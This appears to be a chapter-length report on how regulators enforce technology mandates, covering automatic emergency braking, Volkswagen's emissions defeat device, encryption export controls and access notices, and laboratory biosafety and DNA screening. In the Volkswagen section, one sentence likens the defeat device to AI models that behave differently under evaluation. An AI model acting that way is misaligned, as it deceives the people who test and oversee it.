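No manufacturer has to meet the automatic emergency braking standard yet. As issued, it applies to vehicles built from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. In 2024, the agency had supported the rule with tests in which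 many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the targets, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. The two results are compatible because the earlier tests did not show that every model could pass.

Safety groups object to the proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls it an "unnecessary delay" and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A court challenge to the standard is on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The 2029 date remains the law unless NHTSA adopts the change.

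### Type approval in Europe

The European Union uses type approval, which requires an authority to approve a car model before it can be sold. The manufacturer applies to the authority of any member state, and a designated laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests. The approval is then valid in every member state. The manufacturer certifies that each car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production continues to match it.

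Approval before sale can catch a bad design before any customer drives the car. A maker that fails also loses sales, which is a heavier and faster penalty than most fines. The weakness is that the maker supplies the car for testing, whereas NHTSA buys its own from a dealer. National authorities also have some reason to be lenient, since a maker can seek approval in another country, much as a shipowner can change flags.

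The United States uses self-certification for some vehicle standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue an exhaust emissions certificate before a maker may sell a model. The American emissions system is therefore closer to type approval. Volkswagen's diesels obtained approval in both the United States and Europe.

### The seat-belt interlock

Drivers can undo a standard even when makers obey it completely. For cars built from August 1973, NHTSA let makers choose between automatic protection, such as air bags, and an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Most makers chose the interlock, and it became standard on 1974 models. Enforcing the rule at the factory was about as easy as enforcing a ballast tank requirement, because anyone with the key could check the interlock.

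Drivers hated the interlock. The seat sensor could mistake a bag of shopping for a passenger, and then the car would not start. Many owners disconnected the wiring or kept the belt buckled behind them. In October 1974 Congress forbade NHTSA to require interlocks, or even to accept them as a way of meeting a standard. The same law barred makers, dealers and repair shops, but not owners, from disabling safety equipment.

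Enforcing the rule against owners would have meant inspecting millions of cars for a loose wire, a problem that segregated ballast tanks did not pose. The interlock also lacked the public legitimacy that Markell and Glicksman consider necessary.

The AEB standard addresses this risk more carefully. It bars manufacturers from providing an off switch, except in police vehicles and for modes such as towing, and the system must normally return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car. Drivers have less reason to resent the system because it requires nothing of them until a crash is near. They might resent frequent braking for no reason, and NHTSA has asked for data on that in its new proposal.

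### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

The Volkswagen case concerned emissions rules, which the EPA and the California Air Resources Board enforce under the Clean Air Act, not NHTSA's safety standards. It still shows how a performance standard can fail when the product detects that it is being tested.

Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Such software is a defeat device, a feature that makes a product perform better in tests than in normal use.

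The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the fraud through a study that it hoped would show that diesels sold under the strict American limits were clean in real driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the boots of three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, one of them between Los Angeles and Seattle. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory.

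Volkswagen blamed technical problems and, in December 2014, began a recall to install new software. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device. Regulators had granted type approval for about seven model years without detecting the fraud, but their power to withhold approval helped force the admission.

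The EPA's notice of violation that month covered about 482,000 cars in the United States and put their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Later notices added cars with larger engines and brought the U.S. total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States.

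Penalties on that scale were legally possible from the start, but the chance of detection was low and they did not deter the company. Testing a thousand more cars on the same rollers would not have raised that chance, because every car had the defeat device and the software made it pass the laboratory test every time. A single drive with portable equipment made detection much more likely. The same difficulty affects any product that can detect when someone is testing it, including AI models that behave differently under evaluation.

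Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. A week after its notice, the EPA told carmakers it might test any car under conditions a driver could reasonably meet in normal use. Its inspector general then audited whether the agency could detect and prevent emissions fraud. EPA OIG (2018) cautions that even effective controls give reasonable rather than absolute assurance.

The European Union began to require road emissions tests with portable equipment for new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, an allowance the Union later tightened. Since September 2020 member states have also had to test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. European authorities now do some of the checking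 after sale that NHTSA has always done, though models still need approval before they are sold.

### Software updates after sale

A test shows what one car did with one version of its software, and Volkswagen also exploited this limit. In its guilty plea, it admitted using software updates to make cars already on the road better at recognising a test, while telling customers that the updates would make the cars work better.

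Software updates can also make enforcement easier. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, over Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. NHTSA had investigated a series of crashes and was concerned that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but agreed to send the cars new software with more warnings and checks. A third of recalled vehicles usually go unrepaired, mainly because owners have to take them to a dealer, but Tesla's owners could get this update without a visit.

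It was harder to establish whether the repair worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because updated cars had continued to crash. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The company could confirm from its records that a car had received the update, but not that its driver was now watching the road. The recall was for a defect rather than a breach of a standard, so the new version had no set test to pass.

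When a car's software can be updated wirelessly, a regulator has to know which version it tested and which version is on the road. United Nations Regulation 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires makers to keep an auditable system for managing updates and to identify the software relevant to approval. If an update affects an approved feature, the maker may need a new or extended approval. American safety law has no such approval step. The maker remains responsible for defects, but NHTSA learns little about how a car performs after an update from a test done before it.

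### The ban on Chinese and Russian software

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a ban in the same industry to stop foreign governments from collecting data through connected cars or taking control of them remotely. The ban covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software that drives it without a human. Makers may not sell passenger vehicles with such software if it comes from suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The ban also covers imports of connection hardware from those suppliers. Makers with sufficient ties to either country may not sell new connected cars in the United States without the department's authorisation, even if they build them there.

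That last part is comparatively easy to enforce, because a car company is large, has to sell openly, and usually has its ownership on record. Enforcing the ban on components is much harder. A component is illegal because of its origin, so legal and illegal versions may be identical, and inspection cannot settle which is which. A laboratory could take a car apart and find a chip with a manufacturer's name on it, but the code would not reveal who wrote it or who owned the company that employed them.

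The department therefore relies on declarations. Makers and importers must check their suppliers, certify that their products comply, and keep the supporting records for ten years. The department can demand those records and penalise false declarations. In this way the ban works much like a process duty. It resembles self-reporting under the American water law, except that a sewage plant can measure its waste water, while a car maker has to trust what its suppliers report about their own suppliers. Some of those suppliers are in countries where American investigators cannot go.

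The rule took effect in March 2025. The software ban and the ban on Chinese and Russian makers apply from model year 2027, so they cover cars now in showrooms. The hardware ban applies from model year 2030. Software that suppliers finished before March 17, 2026, is exempt as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or changes it afterwards. To check that exemption, the department needs to know who wrote the code and when.

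## Encryption: the export ban and the attempts to require government access

The American ban on Chinese car software covers code inside a car, which someone has to ship and sell openly, but anyone who has an encryption program can send a perfect copy abroad in seconds. Until 2000, the United States nevertheless used an export ban to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Since the 1990s, it and other governments have also tried to make companies give officials access to encrypted data.

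### Key length and the work of a search

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at a million a second | Time on a machine a billion times faster |
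|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | A thousandth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | 72 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^16 years |

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, showing that keys of that length were no longer long enough. No foreseeable computer could search through all possible 128-bit keys.

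The export ban's threshold, key length, was unusually clear. A licensing officer could read it in a product's specification and did not have to judge what the buyer would use the product for.

### The 40-bit limit

American law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software for export after a quick review if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

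Netscape, the leading browser maker, responded with two editions, one with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The strong edition was harder to obtain, so many Americans used the weak one too. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find the key to a session encrypted by the export edition, which took eight days.

Banks needed better protection than that, so the government made an exception for them. Export browsers could switch to 128-bit encryption when a bank's website presented a special certificate. The exported browsers therefore already contained the strong code, and a free Australian program called Fortify unlocked it for every site.

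Lotus, which made the office software Notes, accepted a different arrangement in 1996, in effect agreeing to a government access requirement in return for permission to export. Its international edition used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits along with each message, in a form that the National Security Agency (NSA) could read. The agency had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while everyone else had to find all 64.

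At the end of 1996 the government transferred control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and offered other companies a similar exchange, letting them export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the ban. Companies could now sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and browser makers stopped producing export editions. Authors could also post free source code online if they notified the government.

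### PGP and the Bernstein case

The best-known violation of the ban began as a response to a proposed mandate. In 1991 a United States Senate bill included a non-binding resolution calling on makers of secure communications equipment to build in government access. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away before the Senate dropped the measure. He explains in a sworn declaration, published by the EFF, that he wanted the program to spread widely before such encryption became illegal.

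Someone put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, though he maintained that he had not posted it himself. *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996, and declined to charge anyone else over the posting. PGP became the most widely used email encryption software in the world, according to Stanford CIS's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002).

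It was also hard to define what the ban covered, because the same source code could be printed in a book or stored electronically. In January 1995 MIT Press asked for approval to export a book containing PGP's source code, which it published that March. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains why either answer was risky for the government. If it let the book go abroad, it could hardly prosecute someone for sending the same text electronically. If it refused, a court would probably have overturned the refusal on free speech grounds and endangered the whole system of control. The State Department had already tried to separate the two forms in 1994, when it allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with printed source code but ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a defence article. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP,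 which ran to thousands of pages, and turned it back into a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals court panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that decision, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. American courts therefore never settled whether the export ban on published code was lawful, although a second appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

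### Which exporters obeyed

Large software companies obeyed the ban. They sold openly, so the government was almost certain to notice an illegal export, and the penalty could be ten years in prison and $1 million for each violation. They also needed licences for their future products. Both p and F in the deterrence condition were therefore high.

For people who copied free software, p was close to zero. They had no sales to lose, and nothing in a copy shows who carried it across a border. The breakout time was the time it took to download a file. Once one copy was abroad, its recipients could make more, so a later conviction would not have restored control.

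The export ban did not apply to encryption written by foreign programmers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, though not all were strong.

The ban therefore kept strong encryption out of the products that most people used, but anyone who looked for it could still get it. This may have helped the NSA, since many of the people it wanted to listen to would have used whatever came with their computers. But the ban failed to keep the technology from determined foreign governments and criminal groups.

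### The weak modes discovered in 2015

The export rules kept causing harm long after American companies no longer had to obey them. When a browser connects to a secure website, they first use a public key to agree on a secret session key. Breaking a common kind of public key requires factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every possible key, so these public keys have to be much longer than session keys. The rules had limited export products to 512-bit public keys for this step, and many servers continued to support these keys so that old browsers could still connect.

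In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited servers' continued support for export-grade encryption. An attacker between the browser and the website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could factor the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and then read or change the traffic. More than a third of the secure web servers in one scan still accepted export-grade keys, and the NSA's own public website was vulnerable.

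Two months later another team published Logjam, a related attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Browser makers fixed both problems with updates. FREAK depended on faulty software as well as the old modes, so the export ban was only part of the cause. But the ban had led companies to build deliberate weaknesses into products worldwide, and nobody had a list of where they remained.

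### Clipper and the wiretap law

While the export ban was in force, the United States government tried two ways to keep its access to domestic communications. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

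Clipper was voluntary, so it wasn't strictly a mandate. The government hoped to establish it by buying Clipper phones itself and making them easier to export. Few others, least of all foreign customers, wanted a phone to which the American government held the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design. The government abandoned the plan within a few years. Nobody had broken a rule by refusing to buy the chip, so the plan's failure is better evidence about demand than about enforcement.

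The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that they can intercept a particular customer's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. Carriers hold licences and own expensive equipment that they cannot move abroad, so the government knew whom to regulate. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. Compliance was still slow, and regulators extended the deadline from October 1998 to June 2000. They later applied the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network.

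Each wiretap order also tests compliance, because investigators find out at once if a carrier cannot deliver the call. An inspector therefore does not need to trust a certificate or examine the equipment. But a carrier does not have to decrypt messages that its customers have encrypted, unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress thus imposed the duty on companies it could find and left out software that customers could install themselves.

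Intruders can also use a wiretap function. In 2004 and 2005 unknown people secretly activated the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The American law did not apply in Greece, but the exchanges had a similar function. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several American carriers, stolen call records and the private communications of a small number of people, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. Officials then advised people to use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys.

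The Chinese intruders also exploited ordinary weaknesses in the carriers' networks. They would have had reason to break in without the 1994 law, but the law gave them an additional target. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law also obliged carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

### The British notice to Apple

Britain has tried to extend an access mandate from carriers to encrypted data stored online. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple received one concerning iCloud, its online storage service. Apple ordinarily holds the keys to much of the data customers store there. With an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, only the customer's devices have the keys, so Apple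 cannot read the data even under a warrant.

In February 2025 Apple stopped letting British users switch the feature on, though existing users kept it for the time being. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, describes this as, in effect, apparent compliance with the notice, although its terms are still secret. Users in other countries could still switch it on in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

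In their ruling, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe how the dispute has developed since then. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to acknowledge for almost two years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing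 on that in the first half of 2027.

Enforcers of the tanker rules had help from shipyards, insurers and port inspectors, who could all read the equipment requirement and check a ship against it. But only Apple and the government know exactly what the secret notice demands, so outsiders cannot check compliance or warn of a security problem in the solution.

The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and that the same should apply to online data. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used for years to help the police. Cryptographers answer that a search warrant for one house does not weaken the locks on every other house. A company that can decrypt any customer's data has to protect that ability from thieves, corrupt employees and foreign governments, and the carrier intrusions show how such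 protection can fail.

They also disagree about how criminals would respond. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services when they learned that one gave the police access. Some criminals do leave ordinary services for specialized tools. EncroChat, a company that sold modified phones for private messaging, had about 60,000 users, many of them criminals, when French and Dutch police penetrated its network in 2020. But those users still depended on a company, which gave the police a single network to attack. The case supports the GCHQ officials' view that few offenders manage their own encryption.

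### Scanning messages in the European Union

The European Union has considered a different kind of access, in which software searches messages for evidence of child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order a messaging service to carry out such searches, even if it used end-to-end encryption. Since the service would not have the keys, the search would have to run on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption, a method called client-side scanning. To find known images, the software computes a short digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a database of fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. New images and attempts to groom children have no fingerprints to match, so finding them requires software that estimates what a picture or conversation contains, and this software makes more mistakes.

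A July 2025 draft limited the scanning to images and web links. Nearly 500 researchers still objected, as Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports. The messaging service Signal said it would leave the EU if the law passed, according to heise's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its position.

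Services can still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary law that passed in July 2026 and runs until April 3, 2028. The previous law lapsed on April 3, 2026, when the EU institutions failed to agree on an extension. Child protection groups had warned in IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that a lapse would have immediate consequences. The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France voted for it but called that wording too broad in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

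*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let services search for known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wants searches only of specific suspects, for known material and with prior approval. On December 1, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, showed that the rules on voluntary scanning might lose their explicit protection for encrypted messages. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association fears that this would open the way to client-side scanning. The negotiators are due to finish on December 8, 2026, but remain divided on the main points.

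Both sides have pressed them in the final days. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, urged Ireland to secure an agreement "without delay". *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicises a letter from nearly 600 scientists against scanning the messages of people who are not suspects.

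### Whether copying defeats mandates too

If a program's source code is public, a mandate to include an access feature is as easy to evade as an export ban. Anyone able to compile the program can delete the feature and share the result. A user can also encrypt a file before sending it through the unmodified official application. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* makes this objection to client-side scanning, and adds that offenders could defeat it by compressing images or placing them in a presentation. Safeguards in open-weight AI models are similarly hard to enforce because users can modify the models on their own computers. Computer chips are different because each one has to be manufactured and shipped.

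Mandates work better against services. Apple has offices in Britain and customers it wants to keep, so it cannot ignore a notice the way an anonymous programmer could. When Apple closed Advanced Data Protection to new British users, it kept the keys to the backups of everyone there who had not already switched the feature on, so investigators could still obtain that data with a warrant. If Signal left the European Union, however, it would satisfy a scanning law without giving investigators any messages, and people who already had the program might keep using it through connections abroad.

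Governments can use the same companies to enforce bans. In April 2024 Apple removed Signal and WhatsApp from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. That stopped most people in China from installing them in the usual way, but did not delete copies already on their phones.

When software is easy to copy, an access mandate has one advantage over an export ban. The ban was meant to keep encryption from foreign users, and a single leaked copy could supply everyone who wanted it. A mandate keeps some of its value after a leak, because investigators can still read the data of any suspect who stays with a compliant service. How much depends on how many of the people they most want to investigate have switched to something else. The mandate's security risk falls mainly on people who keep using compliant services.

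## Biology: laboratory rules, research pauses and the weapons ban

Microbes, like encryption software, can be copied. Anyone with a few living cells can grow more, so someone could regrow a whole stock from one vial that a ban missed. But handling dangerous microbes safely takes special rooms, equipment and trained staff, and inspectors can visit those. Governments have applied safety mandates, funding bans and a weapons treaty to much the same laboratories, which makes it possible to compare how well each works.

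### Biosafety levels and what makes them binding

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds to the precautions of the one below.

| Level | Intended for | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Sink, door, benches that staff can clean |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease | Restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that may splash or spray |
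| 3 | Microbes that can kill if inhaled | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Often fatal diseases with no vaccine or treatment | Isolated zone, filtered air, sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply |

In the United States, the biosafety levels come from an advisory manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research. Two other sets of rules make such precautions binding on some laboratories.

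The first is the NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976 and cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They are enforced mainly through funding. NIH (2026) calls them a "term and condition of award", so an institution that breaks them can lose its grants, while a company that takes no NIH money can usually ignore them. Each institution must have a biosafety committee and report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement (*Request for Comment*, 2026) that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins but would still apply only to institutions with NIH support.

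The second set of rules applies to everyone, whoever pays for the research. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Possessing one without registering is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. This is a ban with licences, like the American water pollution law. Applicants must list their rooms, agents, staff and planned work, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. Approval can be slow. Of the 15 new applications under review that year, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019.

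### What inspectors can and cannot see

Select agent inspectors examine a laboratory's rooms and documents to check whether the doors close, whether someone has tested the air filters and whether the inventory matches what is in the freezer. They can't see how staff work when no inspector is there, and the American accidents of 2014 happened during routine work.

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax samples to kill the bacteria and passed them to less secure laboratories before confirming that the treatment had worked. By the agency's first count, about 75 employees might have been exposed to live anthrax, though none fell ill. In July the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with a dangerous one and sent the contaminated sample to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients had noticed the problem in May, but the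 CDC's leaders did not learn of it for about six weeks.

In 2015 the Defense Department discovered a larger failure. For about a decade an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out anthrax samples that it believed were dead, and at least 86 laboratories had received live ones. The Army laboratory had treated the samples to kill the anthrax and then tested them for live spores, but the tests missed the survivors. An inspector reading its records would probably have found both the treatment and the test in order. Regulators later required laboratories to validate such treatments, which added a performance test to what had been mostly a check of paperwork.

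The select agent programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some unannounced. It did not suspend or revoke any registration, and it referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and records. Laboratories reported nine losses. In one case the material was later found, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as material that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory.

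Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a category that includes needle-stick injuries and spills outside a safety cabinet. None made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a listed microbe in a patient's sample, reported 190 of them. That may mean registered laboratories are safer, but hospital staff also have a harder task, because they often don't know what a sample contains until they have handled it.

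In 2025, the latest year with inspection figures, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports and found two violations serious enough to require immediate action. A lapse in federal funding limited the program's work for 43 days that year.

The programme infers from its small number of compliance problems that most registered laboratories obey the rules. Its safety record supports this: it knows of no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from regulated work since 2003. But as with Giles's environmental data, a low count can also mean that inspectors miss violations. In 2014, laboratory staff and the recipients of a shipment, rather than inspectors, discovered the mistakes.

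### Material that nobody declared

Smallpox is more tightly restricted than any other pathogen. After vaccination eradicated the disease, countries agreed through the World Health Organization to keep the virus at only two sites, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. American law punishes unauthorised possession with at least 25 years in prison. Yet in July 2014 staff clearing out a government cold-storage room near Washington found 327 old vials. Six had smallpox labels, and the CDC grew live virus from two. The vials probably dated from between 1946 and 1964.

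A heavy penalty could not deter people who didn't know the vials were there, and inspecting the two official sites could not have revealed a third. But once someone found the vials, nobody needed a safety test or evidence of intent to know they were in the wrong place.

Select agents have been discovered at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003, according to a government notice cited in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. In 2024 regulators proposed a special form for reporting such discoveries, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*.

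A laboratory can also fall outside both sets of rules. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse and found an illegal laboratory inside, with infectious material and hundreds of mice. It was a private business, and the CDC reported no select agents there, so neither the NIH Guidelines nor the select agent programme gave anyone a reason to inspect it. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that a court has convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports a further sentencing delay in October.

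Border checks catch some material on its way to such places. Atanda (2026) writes in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order and ship it to researchers. Some orders could supply part of a dangerous organism, so many companies compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. A mandate to screen orders regulates the suppliers instead of everyone who might misuse the DNA. The EPA took the same approach when it changed the containers for paraquat.

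The United States has relied mostly on voluntary screening since it first issued guidance in 2010. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that attest to screening. It was to apply from April 2025, but an executive order in May gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* describes a June 2026 letter in which scientists, technologists and former officials asked lawmakers to make screening compulsory.

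An attestation shows only that a company promises to screen. To find out whether the screening works, someone has to place an order. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised requests for fragments of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The companies had not necessarily broken any rule, but the test exposed a weakness that an attestation would not have revealed. NHTSA likewise tests cars it buys from ordinary dealers.

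A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial test orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The bill would also have suppliers support ways of detecting orders split between several companies, which no single company can recognise from its own records. Laboratories that own a machine for making DNA are harder to regulate this way because they don't have to order it.

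### Pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. Supporters say this work helps scientists recognise dangerous changes in natural pathogens and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could cause the kind of outbreak the research is meant to prevent.

In October 2014, after that summer's accidents, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The government could easily enforce the pause on new funding because refusing a grant takes no inspection. Deciding which experiments the pause covered was harder, and NIH soon exempted several projects it had halted.

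One disputed case was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH decided that the planned coronavirus experiments fell outside the pause, but required the group to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which the group denied. NIH also asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks but did not receive them. The numerical limit made the duty clearer, but NIH still depended on the grant-holder to report the result and on a foreign laboratory to supply the evidence.

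The pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review panel for the riskiest proposals. Funding agencies decided which projects to send to the panel, and in its first years it reviewed only a handful.

The executive order of May 2025 that reopened the DNA screening rules also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a permanent policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, more than a year after the order, bans federal funding for such research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition.

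Earlier rules centred on a list of regulated pathogens, but the new policy relies on a judgement of risk, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or changing which hosts it can infect. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The first condition alone would cover a lot of ordinary work, since scientists often adapt human viruses to infect mice. The decision therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which requires a prediction. Under a footnote to the policy, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

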